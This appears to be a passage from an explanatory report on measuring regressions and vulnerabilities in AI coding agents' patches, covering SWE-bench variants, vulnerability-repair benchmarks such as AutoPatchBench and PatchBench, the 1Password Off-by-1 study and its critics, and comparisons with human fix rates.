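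| Purushothaman and Perry | Telephone switch | A later bug fix changes the same lines | Nearly 40% |
| Yin and colleagues | Four operating systems | The fix is incorrect and affected users | 14.8–24.4% |
| Li and Paxson | 682 open-source projects | A later commit completes or corrects a security fix | 7% incomplete, 5% harmful |
| Xiao and colleagues | Linux kernel | The fix for one regression causes another | 3.9% |
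| LWN, as reported by Wysocki | Linux stable updates | A change causes a regression | 0.6–1.4% and 2.2–9.6% |

The measured rate of bad fixes can depend on the definition, even within one dataset. In Li and Paxson's data, 22% of vulnerabilities had more than one commit, and excluding those whose commits all arrived within a day lowers this to 14%. About 11% had a fix that was incomplete or harmful, and 5% had one that did new damage. If a vendor's agent breaks something in 8% of its security fixes, the fair comparison is with the 5%, although the vendor could truthfully say that 8% is lower than the 11%, which includes incomplete fixes.

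The length of follow-up matters just as much. The typical harmful fix in the sample took 33 days to correct, so a study that stopped after 30 days would have missed more than half of them, and an even larger share of the incomplete ones. Comparing an agent's 30-day rate with a human rate based on years of history would therefore bias the result in the agent's favor.

The mix of bugs can also distort the comparison. If a team gives its agent the simple bugs and its senior developers the concurrency bugs, the developers may well have a higher rate of bad fixes even if they are better at both kinds. A fair baseline must come from people fixing similar bugs in the same projects, with the same definition of a bad fix and the same follow-up period. Current repository studies try to build one by comparing agent changes with human changes made alongside them.

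## Benchmarks that run tests before and after a change

In archive studies, researchers have to wait for somebody to notice a defect and then work out which change caused it. Benchmarks avoid both problems by running the same tests on a project before and after a single change.

### One verdict from two sets of tests

SWE-bench, a benchmark by Jimenez and colleagues, takes each task from an issue that a project's developers have already fixed. Its tests fall into two sets, according to their results before and after the developers' patch. The "fail-to-pass" tests check the repair, and the "pass-to-pass" tests check that other behaviour still works. The agent gets the issue and the old code and submits a patch. The benchmark's software then applies the patch to a fresh copy of the project and runs both sets of tests. The score is the percentage of patches that pass every test in both sets,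 as *UTBoost* (2025) explains. Many researchers use SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that OpenAI selected after 93 professional developers had checked that the issues were clear and the tests appropriate.

This rule is strict about regressions, but it gives harmful patches the same zero as ineffective ones, as the Claude 2 results showed. *SWE-Cycle* (2026) describes a patch for Django, a Python web framework, that correctly repaired the reported fault but made five previously passing tests fail, so SWE-bench would also give it zero.

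Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026), in *TDAD*, looked at what the single verdict leaves out. They ran Qwen3-Coder 30B, a small open-weight model, on 100 Verified tasks in three setups: with a default prompt, with a prompt that told it to write tests before code, and with their own tool, which lists the tests each file is likely to affect.

| Set-up | Tasks resolved | Patches that broke a test | Tests broken in total |
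|---|---|---|---|
| Default prompt | 31 | 26 of 86 | 562 |
| Tests-first prompt | 31 | 25 of 75 | 799 |
| List of affected tests | 29 | 25 of 74 | 155 |

The list of affected tests slightly lowered the SWE-bench score, but it led to 72% fewer broken tests than the default. The tests-first prompt led to 42% more broken tests than the default, with no change in the score.

That 72% is less impressive than it looks, because nearly all of it comes from two tasks in astropy, an astronomy library. On one, the default patch broke all 322 tests and the patch made with the list broke 12. On the other, the default patch broke all 80 tests, while the model with the list submitted nothing and so broke none. These two tasks account for 390 of the 407 tests saved. The number of patches that broke any tests hardly changed.

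A patch that breaks 322 tests at once has probably just stopped the program from loading. That is one defect, and anyone who ran the program would notice it. Counting broken tests therefore exaggerates loud failures, while counting patches that broke at least one test treats a small slip and a wrecked project alike. It makes sense to report both. (The rates themselves are probably too high for the best current agents, because Alonso and colleagues ran a compressed model on consumer hardware.)

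SWE-bench's software already records which pass-to-pass tests fail, but the leaderboards leave this out, and Alonso and colleagues argue that the omission rewards aggressive patching. Some newer benchmarks do publish it. *SWE-bench Science* (2026), which tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and six other set-ups, reports separately the fraction of failing tests that a patch repairs and the fraction of passing tests that it preserves. A patch gets full marks for preservation if no relevant test passed beforehand, which is generous. Fractions can also make an agent look better than it is. In a five-task pilot in *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), an agent passed 80% of the hidden tests on average but resolved only one task.

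### Testing accepted patches again

A patch can pass both sets of tests and still break something. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the issue, so it can miss regressions that the project's other tests would catch. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) ran all of the developers' tests on accepted patches from three tools and found that an average of 7.8% were wrong. One patch changed how a function encoded data, so the existing decoding function could no longer read the result. The test that caught this was in a file that SWE-bench doesn't run.

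These failures are regressions, so their rate gives a rough limit for the break-even rule. If $q$, the chance that an accepted patch adds harm, is at least 0.078, and $p$, the chance that it removes harm, is at most 1, then $p/q$ is at most about 13. Merging such patches helps on average only if a typical regression adds less than about 13 times as much harm as a typical repair removes. For the unscreened Claude 2 patches, the limit was 0.29. Agents have improved since then, but much of the difference comes from rejecting patches that fail the tests.

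All of this still relies on tests that the developers happened to write. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to write harder ones. It first looks for patch-related code that no test runs, and writes tests for it. It then generates wrong patches that pass the existing tests, and writes new tests to catch them.

One Django task shows the kind of mistake this exposes. The developers' patch converted a database password to text before passing it to another program, which accepts only text. The original test used a text password, so it didn't detect that 25 accepted patches left out the conversion. Those patches would fail for anyone whose password was stored as a number.

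Yu and colleagues applied their tests to 11,041 accepted patches from the 30 leading agents on the Verified leaderboard at the end of 2025, and rejected 2,184 of them. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth. On the same patches, the extra tests from UTBoost, an earlier project with a similar aim, had much less effect:

| Extra tests | Accepted patches rejected | Average fall in score |
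|---|---|---|
| All of the developers' own tests (three tools) | 7.8% | 4.5 points |
| UTBoost's generated tests (30 agents) | 1.0% | 0.7 points |
| Yu and colleagues' tests, without 53 doubtful tasks (30 agents) | 15.2% | 11.2 points |
| Yu and colleagues' tests, with those tasks corrected (30 agents) | 19.8% | 14.6 points |

So the share of accepted patches found to be wrong depends heavily on how thoroughly someone checks them. In the 53 doubtful tasks, the new tests were too narrow because they required details specific to the developers' solution. Yu and colleagues found these tasks by hand and corrected the tests. Even without those tasks, the tests reject 15.2% of the patches, so the main result holds.

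The 19.8% includes incomplete fixes, so it should not be read as the rate of new damage. In a sample of 100 rejected patches, 35 were incomplete fixes, which repaired the main case but missed others, and 47 contained logic errors, which may or may not have broken something that used to work. In the break-even rule, stronger tests mostly lower $p$, and it is less clear how much they raise $q$.

The same method also lowered scores on a sample from SWE-bench Pro, a more difficult benchmark, by an average of 16.5 points. *Agentic Software Engineering* (2025) cites an earlier manual audit that cut GPT-4's score on SWE-bench from 12.47% to 3.97%. It also reports OpenAI's warning that SWE-bench Verified is increasingly contaminated, meaning that models may have seen the tasks or solutions in training. A model that has memorized the developers' patch will probably break less than it would in unfamiliar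 code, so contamination could hide regressions and inflate the number of repairs.

### Many changes to the same code

In real projects, an agent's mistakes stay in the code because it isn't reset to a clean copy after each task. The agent's later edits can also break its earlier work.

*SWE-sweep* (Lieret, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 100 repositories containing 4,068 known bugs and asked them to fix as many as possible, without saying what or where the bugs were. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fixed 4.7%. The difficulty was mostly in finding the bugs, since Sol fixed 75.3% of those in a subset of 20 repositories when given the issue reports.

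Lieret and colleagues also tested the code after every 20 actions in 400 of the runs. In 42 runs, an edit undid at least one earlier repair. The agents restored most of the undone repairs, and only 28 repairs that had worked at some point were missing at the end.

Under the rules in the prompt, breaking any existing test would reduce an agent's score to zero, but other unnecessary or harmful edits carried no penalty. Sol's median patch was about 500 lines long, and across four models only 17% to 28% of the files that agents changed were ones the developers had changed to fix the known bugs. Lieret and colleagues chose not to penalise extra edits because some may repair real bugs that nobody has reported. That is a fair reason, but it means the score measures gross benefit, with a safeguard only against harm that existing tests can detect.

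Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-CI*, followed agents through longer projects. Each of the 100 tasks starts from an old version of a Python project, and the goal is to reach a version that is on average 233 days and 71 commits later. In each round, one agent reads the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, and a second agent changes the code to meet them. A task can run for up to 20 rounds.

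After each round, a formula called the normalized change compares the number of passing tests with the numbers at the start and at the target:

$$a = \begin{cases} \dfrac{n - n_{\text{start}}}{n_{\text{target}} - n_{\text{start}}} & \text{if } n \ge n_{\text{start}} \\[2ex] \dfrac{n - n_{\text{start}}}{n_{\text{start}}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where:

- $n$ is the number of tests that pass on the current code.
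- $n_{\text{start}}$ is the number that pass on the code at the start.
- $n_{\text{target}}$ is the number that pass on the target code, which the human developers wrote.

A score of 1 means the agent has closed the whole gap, 0 means it has made no net progress, and −1 means every test that passed at the start now fails.

Suppose 80 tests pass at the start and 100 at the target. One agent fixes 18 failing tests and breaks 3 that used to pass. Another fixes 15 and breaks none. Both end with 95 passing tests, so both score 15/20, or 0.75. Unlike SWE-bench's verdict, the formula subtracts harm from benefit, but a user who relied on one of the three broken features would not consider the two agents equal.

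The formula also penalizes serious damage lightly. In this example, each test gained above the starting point adds 1/20 to the score, but each test lost below it subtracts only 1/80. An agent that gains 15 tests on one such task and loses 40 on another scores 0.75 and −0.5, so its average is positive even though 25 fewer tests pass than before it started. Chen and colleagues use two scales so that scores always lie between −1 and 1 and tasks of different sizes are comparable.

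EvoScore combines the $N$ rounds of a task into a weighted average:

$$e = \frac{\gamma a_1 + \gamma^2 a_2 + \dots + \gamma^N a_N}{\gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots + \gamma^N}$$

Here $a_1$ is the normalized change after the first round, $a_2$ after the second, and so on. When $\gamma$ is 1, every round counts equally, and higher values give later rounds more weight. If an agent scores 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 in three rounds, its EvoScore is 0.5 when $\gamma$ is 1 and about 0.61 when $\gamma$ is 2. An agent with the same scores in reverse order gets 0.5 and about 0.39. The idea is that badly structured code will make later rounds harder, so an agent that takes shortcuts should score lower in them.

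Neither measure shows how often an agent broke something, so Chen and colleagues also report the zero-regression rate, the share of tasks in which the agent never made a passing test fail. Most of the 20 models they tested scored below 0.25, and only two, both versions of Claude Opus, exceeded 0.5.

This is a demanding standard, since a single broken test in any round counts against the agent, even if the agent fixes it in the next round. If each round has a 7% chance of causing a regression, only about 23% of 20-round tasks will have none. If the chance is 3%, about 54% will have none. Weaker models also tend to use more rounds, which gives them more opportunities to break something. The instructions also forbade the agents to run any tests, whereas developers normally let an agent test its work and correct it. The results suggest that regressions are common when agents work over many rounds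 without running tests, but they probably overstate the rate in ordinary use.

They are also from March 2026, before Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. Newer models always had higher EvoScores than older ones from the same company, so current models may well cause fewer regressions too.

### How earlier changes affect later ones

An agent could also do harm without breaking any test, by leaving code that is harder to change safely. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this by having agents write programs from scratch and then extend them several times. In one problem, agents write a tool that searches Python source files, then in later stages add other programming languages, more complex search patterns and automatic fixes. An agent that wrote the first version for Python alone will have to rewrite much of it.

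The benchmark has 36 problems, divided into 196 stages. At each stage the agent must pass hidden tests for the new features and all the tests from earlier stages. None of the 15 models completed a problem. GPT 5.5 did best, passing the new tests at 28.1% of stages, but it passed both the new and earlier tests at only 14.8%. So at nearly half the stages where it passed the new tests, it failed at least one earlier test. Not all of these failures are regressions, because the agent may never have passed the earlier test.

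Orlanski and colleagues also measured "structural erosion", the share of a program's complexity that is in functions with more than 10 independent paths. They calculate a function's complexity by multiplying its number of paths by the square root of its length in lines. For example, a function with 20 paths and 100 lines has a complexity of 200. If the rest of the program consists of five functions with 4 paths and 25 lines each, they add 100, and erosion is 200/300, or 0.67.

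The agents' code had an average erosion score of 0.68, compared with 0.34 for 473 human repositories. Erosion rose during 77% of the agents' attempts and 53% of the human repositories' histories. The comparison is loose because the agents wrote new programs in a few sessions, while the human repositories include large, established frameworks. But human hobby projects averaged 0.33, so project maturity probably doesn't explain much of the gap.

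It is unclear whether erosion matters for safety. It is a code smell, and reducing it did not reduce failures. When Orlanski and colleagues told GPT 5.5 to avoid bloated code, erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of stages where the model passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%.

In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (October 2026), Pan, Zhang and colleagues tested more directly whether agents' code makes later work harder. They took 100 sequences of three tasks from the histories of 50 Python projects and ran the second and third tasks of each sequence twice. In one run the agent started from code in which the human developers had done the earlier tasks, and in the other from code in which the agent had done them itself. The agent, the instructions and the hidden tests were the same in both runs, so on average any difference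 should come from the starting code.

Five coding systems, each with two models, produced 1,996 pairs of runs. Agents completed the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own code (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 7.2). On the first task of each sequence, where both runs start from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the other direction, so chance is unlikely to explain the 5.6-point gap. Agents starting from their own code did worse by 4.0 points on the second task and 7.2 on the third.

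If success also requires all the tests from earlier tasks to pass, the gap grows to 14.0 points. Almost all of this comes from cases where the agent's starting code already failed one of those tests:

| Agent's own starting code | Pairs | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails an earlier test | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |
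| All pairs | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |

The 1.9% partly reflects how success is defined, because an agent that starts with a failing test can succeed only by fixing a fault it wasn't asked to fix. But inherited failures also interfered with the new work. In the same 1,349 pairs, when only the new task was counted, agents succeeded 7.6 percentage points less often when starting from their own code.

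In one project, an agent had to write a function that reads a list of code changes from text. Its code split the text into lines and lost the line endings. The hidden tests caught this error, but the agent never saw it. On the next task, the agent found its own faulty code, copied the approach and failed again. When the same agent started from the developers' version instead, it copied the correct approach and passed.

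Many of the inherited failures are repairs that were never made rather than new damage. In 28% of cases the agent had produced no valid change for the preceding task. A maintainer would usually notice that a requested feature was missing and ask again, but nobody did so here. The 14-point gap is therefore best seen as the effect of leaving agents to work unsupervised, without access to the tests that would reveal their mistakes. The two models tested, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, are not their makers' strongest, so the gap may be smaller with better models.

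More surprisingly, when the earlier tests passed, agents did as well starting from their own code as from the developers'. After removing the few tasks that earlier changes had already completed or that couldn't be checked, the difference was 2.7 points in favour of the agents' code (interval −0.5 to 6.1). None of the six code properties that Pan and colleagues measured, such as size and complexity, predicted when an agent's earlier changes would hinder its next task. This is some evidence against worrying about untidy code for its own sake, but the sequences were only three tasks long, and erosion may take longer to cause problems.

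One of their cases shows that passing tests can conceal a problem for a while. An agent asked to make a scheduling library work with Python 3 corrected only the lines that the task required. The developer's version instead defined the old Python 2 names for the whole file. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next. Later code used the old names, and 8 of 10 tests then failed in the agent's version. The agent isn't entirely to blame, since the developers wrote that later code knowing that the names existed. In a live project, they would probably have noticed that the names were missing.

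### Defects that tests miss

A failing pass-to-pass test is strong evidence that a change altered something, but not always for the worse. Developers sometimes change behaviour on purpose, and Pan and colleagues had to retire old tests in six sequences for this reason. Some tests are also too strict. Lieret and colleagues rejected a task from SciPy, a scientific library, because its test required the exact wording of an error message that the developers had only just written.

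Passing tests are much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. The existing tests missed all 4,068 bugs in Lieret and colleagues' benchmark. The faulty lines had gone unchanged for a median of 481 days, and the developers took another 293 days to fix them. The same tests would also miss similar bugs introduced by an agent.

Tests that agents write may not help much. *SWE Atlas* (2026) checked such tests by breaking the code they were meant to cover. In one case, the researchers replaced an email-processing function with a line that returned zero. GPT-5.4 had tested the function only on previously seen messages, for which zero is the right answer, so its tests still passed. The agents generally tested what the code should do and rarely tested what should stay unchanged, which regression tests are meant to check.

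Most of these benchmarks also lack the human baseline needed to measure a net effect. SWE-bench treats the developers' patch as correct by definition, so its scores can't be used to estimate how often developers would have broken something on the same tasks. Pan and colleagues do compare agents' code with developers' code, but they selected sequences in which the developers' patches passed every test, so their scores don't measure a net effect either.

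The scores also don't reflect how serious a failure is. Suppose one of the three tests the agent broke in the SWE-CI example checks that a server refuses requests from users who haven't logged in. The agent would still score 0.75, the same as if all three tests checked the layout of a help page.

That security test would at least have failed, but most vulnerabilities don't cause any test to fail. Developers mainly test whether the program does what its users want, while attackers look for inputs that nobody thought to try. The database query that Copilot wrote for data-formulator, with the user's table name pasted in, would presumably return the right data for every ordinary table name. A test would have to supply a malicious name to catch the flaw, and a developer who thought of that would probably have written the query differently. A patch can therefore get a perfect score on any of these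 benchmarks while adding a vulnerability, so security researchers also run scanners or real attacks on the code.

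## Experiments in which models patch known vulnerabilities

Researchers usually test how well agents repair vulnerabilities by giving them the code and an input that triggers the flaw, then checking their patches. As with SWE-bench, success rates are lower when the checks are stricter.

### Six checks for a security patch

Most experiments use some of these checks, listed roughly from cheapest to most expensive:

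| Check | What a passing patch may still get wrong |
|---|---|
| The code compiles | It may not affect the flaw at all |
| The known exploit stops working | Other inputs may still reach the flaw |
| Existing tests pass | It may break behaviour that no test covers |
| New fuzzing finds no crash | The flaw may do damage without a crash, or the fuzzer may miss it |
| Behaviour matches a trusted fix | The two may differ on inputs nobody compared, or the trusted fix may be faulty |
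| An expert confirms that the root cause is gone | The expert may be mistaken |

Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. A fuzzer started from the known exploit tries many similar inputs and can reveal that a patch blocks only the original exploit. But *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) points out that a patch can pass the exploit, test and fuzzing checks while the flaw remains reachable by another route. Expert review is usually reliable but takes too much work to keep up with the number of reported vulnerabilities.

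*PatchBench* (2026) describes a vulnerability in software that runs Ruby programs. The compiler, which translates a program into simpler instructions, sometimes packed the arguments of a function call incorrectly. The component that ran those instructions then read memory it shouldn't have, and crashed. An agent stopped the exploit by patching the string function where the crash happened. But the compiler still produced bad instructions, so the program could now go wrong without any visible sign.

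This seems to be a common pattern. When GPT-5.6 Sol worked in OpenAI's Codex, 81% of its patches changed a function on the crash stack, the list of functions that were active when the program crashed. In many cases that is the right place. But in the 92 tasks where the developers had fixed the flaw somewhere else, 64% of the agents' patches still changed a function on the stack and stopped the exploit. Some of these patches may be sound, since a flaw can have more than one good fix, so the 64% isn't an error rate.

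A new vulnerability rarely has a trusted fix to compare a patch with. *SlicePatch* instead compares the patched program with the original on generated inputs and flags differences in how they respond. This can reveal broken features in a project with few tests, although someone still has to decide which differences the repair was meant to cause. *PatchEval* (2025) runs security and functionality tests and measures how closely the text of a patch resembles the developers' version. Similarity is weaker evidence than test results, because two correct patches can look different and a single wrong character can break a patch that looks nearly identical to the developers'.

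### Success rates under stricter checks

Meta's *AutoPatchBench* (2025) was an early attempt to build the stricter checks into a public benchmark. It uses C and C++ bugs found by fuzzing, each with a verified fix. After a model produces a patch, the benchmark fuzzes the patched program and compares its internal behaviour with that of the verified fix. Meta reports separate rates for generating a patch, passing the fuzzing and passing both checks. Only the last rate is a reasonable estimate of how many flaws the model repaired, though a company could quote the first as its model's success rate.

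The gap between automated checks and expert review can be large. In Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), researchers at Georgia Tech tested ten combinations of agent software and model on 63 crashes from the final of the DARPA AI Cyber Challenge, a US government competition in automated bug-finding and repair. Each agent had up to three attempts per crash. After each attempt, software compiled the patch, ran the project's tests and replayed the crashing input. If any step failed, the agent saw the error output. The researchers then read all 630 patches.

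Between about 20% and 40% of the patches that passed every automated check were wrong. The rounded percentages that Team Atlanta published imply roughly these numbers:

| Agent | Passed automated checks | Correct on review | Wrong on review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 53 of 63 | 33 | 20 |
| Weakest set-up in 2026 | 60 of 63 | 36 | 24 |
| Best set-ups in 2026 | 56 of 63 | 45 | 11 |

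The weakest agent of 2026 looks slightly better than the best when judged only by the automated checks. Those checks also don't show most of the progress since 2025, because the number of passing patches barely rose while the number of wrong ones fell by almost half. Each set-up ran only once, so differences of a few patches mean little.

The reviewers found 145 wrong patches and sorted them by type of fault, placing some under more than one type. The most common fault, in 55 patches, was a change to the program's normal behaviour. For example, several agents correctly checked for a missing value but then made the function return early and skip work it still needed to do. Such changes introduced new defects in about 9% of the 630 patches.

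Another 38 treated the symptom, for instance by enlarging a buffer (an area of memory) when the mistake was in calculating the size. In 28 cases the agent found the right defect but wrote too weak a check. In 15 the agent wrongly trusted a function or data type. In a task based on Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, many agents kept using a length that the attacker supplies in the packet. These three types of failure mostly reduce a patch's benefit, since the old flaw remains, but they don't necessarily make the program worse.

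Team Atlanta also gave one agent several patches that had passed the automated checks and asked it to choose the best. This generally matched or beat the best single agent, perhaps because a correct patch is easier to recognise next to a bad one. Choosing from three patches worked about as well as choosing from more.

Results depend on which vulnerabilities a benchmark includes, as well as on how it checks patches. *PatchBench* selects flaws that developers fixed outside the crash stack, so its tasks are harder than average. *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide for the Open Source Security Foundation (Wheeler, 2026), reports that the best agent solved 59% of the 213 tasks and that 67 tasks were not solved by any agent. *PatchBench*'s researchers had already taken steps to stop models from relying on memorised fixes. *CVE-Bench* has 20 recent vulnerabilities in Python projects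 and leaves out fixes that need major restructuring. Its creator acknowledges that this favours small, self-contained patches. An agent could therefore score high on *CVE-Bench* and low on *PatchBench*.

### The Off-by-1 study

In August 2026 the password-manager company 1Password launched a research group, Off-by-1 Labs, with a much larger experiment. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious vulnerabilities in open-source software, including Chrome, the Linux kernel and the mail server Exim. They chose flaws with complicated official fixes, and only ones disclosed between March and May 2026, so that the models were unlikely to have seen the fixes in training.

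The agents worked in one of three ways: a single attempt, repeated attempts with a validation tool, or free exploration. For each way of working, the researchers wrote nine prompts, some of which contained wrong information about the flaw or how to fix it. Each model produced 20 patches for every combination of prompt and way of working, which made 540 per vulnerability and 6,480 across all models and vulnerabilities. The researchers excluded 400 patches because the model seemed to have looked up the official fix, which left 6,080.

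The headline result is that 53.9% of the patches failed to fix the vulnerability, added a new one, or both. For a net count, failures and new vulnerabilities need to be separate. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile blog post that draws on the details of the paper, quotes its rate of new vulnerabilities as 4.5%. That gives the following split:

| Outcome | Share of patches |
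|---|---|
| Fixed, with behaviour unchanged | 26.0% |
| Fixed, with behaviour wrongly changed | 20.1% |
| Not fixed, with no new vulnerability recorded | 49.4% |
| New vulnerability, whether or not the old one was fixed | 4.5% |

Most of the bad patches were failed repairs, and fewer than one in ten of the 53.9% added a vulnerability. However, the classification records changes in ordinary behaviour only for patches that fixed the flaw, and some of the 49.4% probably broke ordinary behaviour too.

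The grading was unreliable. The two models graded their own and each other's patches, and Mierczuk and colleagues averaged the results. flyingpenguin notes that these grades agreed with the researchers' own review only 65.9% of the time. The graders also treated the official fixes as correct, but the official fix for the Linux flaw contained an off-by-one error (a count or position wrong by one), which the kernel's maintainers corrected in the next commit. The same error appeared in 248 of the 783 patches for that flaw, and the graders caught it in 24. Counting the error as a vulnerability in the other 224 would raise the rate of new vulnerabilities from 4.5% to about 8%.

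The 26.0% may be too high for a similar reason. Around 40% of the Chrome patches with the right overall design moved the flaw into other code instead of removing it, and the graders passed many of these as clean fixes. 1Password says on its page about the research that only 17% of all the patches fixed the vulnerability robustly.

Other criticisms suggest that the study underestimates the models. Wheeler describes a re-analysis by the security firm Trail of Bits, which objected that some prompts told agents to apply the wrong fix or forbade them to test their work, and that the models ran at default reasoning settings. Trail of Bits found that 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) stopped the supplied exploit, but cautioned that this figure greatly overstates the rate of successful repair.

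Wrong prompts are a reasonable thing to test, since developers do misdiagnose bugs. But they make the 26.0% an average over conditions that the researchers chose, and a different mix would have given a different number. 1Password puts the rate of clean fixes at 31% with correct guidance and 15% with incorrect guidance. (For correct guidance, flyingpenguin quotes 65.0% from the paper, so the size of the effect is unclear.)

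A more basic limitation is that the study used only six vulnerabilities. Hundreds of attempts at the same flaw give a precise success rate for that flaw, but little information about others. If the true rates for complicated vulnerabilities have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the average of six would have a standard error of about 10 points, no matter how many patches the models wrote for each. Even with perfect grading, the study could not then distinguish an overall rate of 26% from one of 40%. It also provides little evidence about simple vulnerabilities, which the selection rule excluded.

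1Password has a commercial interest in publicity for its security business, and its results page advertises its products alongside the findings. Trail of Bits has an opposing interest. Its *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a partnership with OpenAI that produced 64 pull requests to open-source projects in its first week, and Mierczuk and colleagues criticise two patches from that project. In *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, Hussain (2026), a former Trail of Bits employee, says the firm was also the previous employer of Mierczuk and both colleagues. Hussain objects that their paper overlooks earlier research, including *AutoPatchBench*, and uses "peer review" to mean comments from three people in the industry. However, 1Password released all 6,480 patches, so others can repeat the checks.

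If $p$ is the 46.1% of patches that fixed the flaw and $q$ is the 4.5% that added a vulnerability, $p/q$ is about 10. Counting the missed Linux errors lowers the ratio to between 5 and 6. The six original flaws were public and had severity scores from 7.8 to 10.0, so a typical new vulnerability is unlikely to be five times as harmful. On security alone, merging every patch unread might well be better than leaving the flaws open. This ignores the features that the patches broke, and the maintainers had already written fixes, so nobody had to leave the flaws open.

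The study has no human baseline of its own. Li and Paxson estimate that 5% of human security fixes introduce new errors of any kind, so the closest equivalent here is the sum of the 20.1% and the 4.5%, or about 25%. The comparison is rough because the 5% estimate is probably too low and the average fix in their data was probably simpler.

1Password reports that each patch attempt cost an average of $2.11 with GPT-5.5 and $2.81 with Opus 4.8, including automated validation. If both models produce clean fixes 26% of the time, a clean fix costs about $8 to $11. Identifying the clean patches costs far more. Mierczuk and colleagues argue that judging a complicated security patch often takes at least as much understanding as writing a good one. If so, the agent may save the expert very little time.

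### Patches that block only the known exploit

Whether a patch that stops only the known exploit does any good depends on what the developers do next. Let $T$ be the number of days until a proper fix arrives if nobody applies the weak patch, and $T'$ the number if somebody does. If the weak patch prevents a share $s$ of the expected harm from attacks, it reduces the total when

$$(1 - s)\,T' < T$$

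Suppose an open flaw causes an expected loss of 10 hours a day and a proper fix would take 30 days, so the total loss is 300 hours. A weak patch that prevents 80% of the harm cuts the loss to 2 hours a day. If the developers keep working on the proper fix, the total falls to 60 hours and the patch clearly helps. If they close the report and nobody notices the mistake for 180 days, about the delay Li and Paxson found for incomplete human fixes, the total is 360 hours. The patch then does net harm, even though it made the software safer during the first 30 days. To break even with that delay, it would have to prevent at least 83% of the harm.

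For an open-source project, $s$ may fall quickly, because attackers can read the public patch to see where to look, and a small change to the exploit may get around it. A weak patch can also increase $T'$ by removing the crash that would have led someone to the flaw. In the Ruby example, a fuzzer that watches for crashes would no longer report the original input, even though the compiler would still be wrong.

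The Off-by-1 figures suggest that patches often stop an exploit without fixing the vulnerability. Trail of Bits found that 86% of patches stopped the exploit, while the study's graders judged that 46.1% fixed the vulnerability. The two figures cover different sets of patches and the grading was poor, but the difference is large enough that a team testing only the exploit would probably accept many incomplete repairs.

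In *P2Patch* (2026), an agent attacks each candidate patch before release, and every working bypass it finds becomes a test that later versions must pass. This repeats for up to four rounds. The final patch must also pass checks for changes in normal behaviour. Two people then independently review it for new security risks, weakened protections and deleted tests. The attacks can show that a patch is incomplete, but failing to find a bypass is weaker evidence that it is complete, particularly if the attacking agent overlooks the same flaws as the agent that wrote the patch.

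When attackers are already using an exploit, applying a weak patch immediately makes sense, provided the developers label the patch as temporary and keep the vulnerability report open. Evaluators should credit the patch only for the attacks it prevents until the proper fix arrives, and subtract any harm it causes by delaying that fix.

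## Experiments on vulnerabilities that agents add during ordinary coding

Most coding tasks are not about security, but an agent may add a vulnerability while building a feature or fixing an ordinary bug. To measure how often this happens, researchers give models such tasks, usually without mentioning security, and check the resulting code for vulnerabilities.

### Vulnerabilities in bug fixes

Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025) used the issues in SWE-bench, which include all kinds of bugs and feature requests. SWE-bench has 2,294 test issues and a training set of about 19,000. In the latest version of the paper, Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from 2024, wrote patches for all of them. The model had no tools; it received each issue with the files the developers had changed and returned new versions of those files.

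Llama's patches introduced 135 confirmed vulnerabilities, and the developers' merged patches for the same issues introduced 12. But vulnerabilities were rare in both groups, at about one per 160 issues for Llama and about one per 1,800 for the developers.

In one case from Qiskit, a library for quantum computing, Llama passed text from the user to Python's `eval` function, which runs whatever code the text contains. The developers' version strictly checked the text first.

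The elevenfold difference is a result about an old model. On the test issues, most of the other systems came much closer to the developers:

| Source of patches | Warnings checked by hand | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Issues affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Llama 3.3 | 14 | 9 | 8 |
| HoneyComb (agent) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| AutoCodeRover (agent) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
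| SWE-agent (agent) | 54 | 4 | 4 |
| OpenHands (agent) | 195 | 44 | 11 |

GPT-5.4 nano is a small model, and a count of three vulnerabilities against two is no evidence of a difference. The agents' patches also came from older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet for OpenHands and AutoCodeRover, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for SWE-agent.

OpenHands is the exception, but three issues account for 35 of its 44 vulnerabilities. One of its patches ran to more than 500,000 lines. Its vulnerable patches changed 344 files on average, compared with 11 for all its patches, so a reviewer could have spotted most of the problems from the size of the change. One smaller patch would have been harder to catch. Django was generating a faulty database query, and the developers fixed it by removing a sorting instruction. OpenHands instead bypassed Django's query system and wrote its own SQL, inserting field names directly into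 the query text. This may allow SQL injection, the same kind of flaw as in Copilot's query for data-formulator.

### From a scanner's warning to a confirmed vulnerability

Sajadi and colleagues ran three static-analysis tools (Bandit, Semgrep and CodeQL) on each changed file before and after the patch, and kept only the new warnings. They kept a file only if at least two tools reported new warnings in it. One researcher then read the remaining warnings and rejected those that posed no plausible threat. This reviewer assumed that an attacker could control the input to any function, which probably led to some overcounting.

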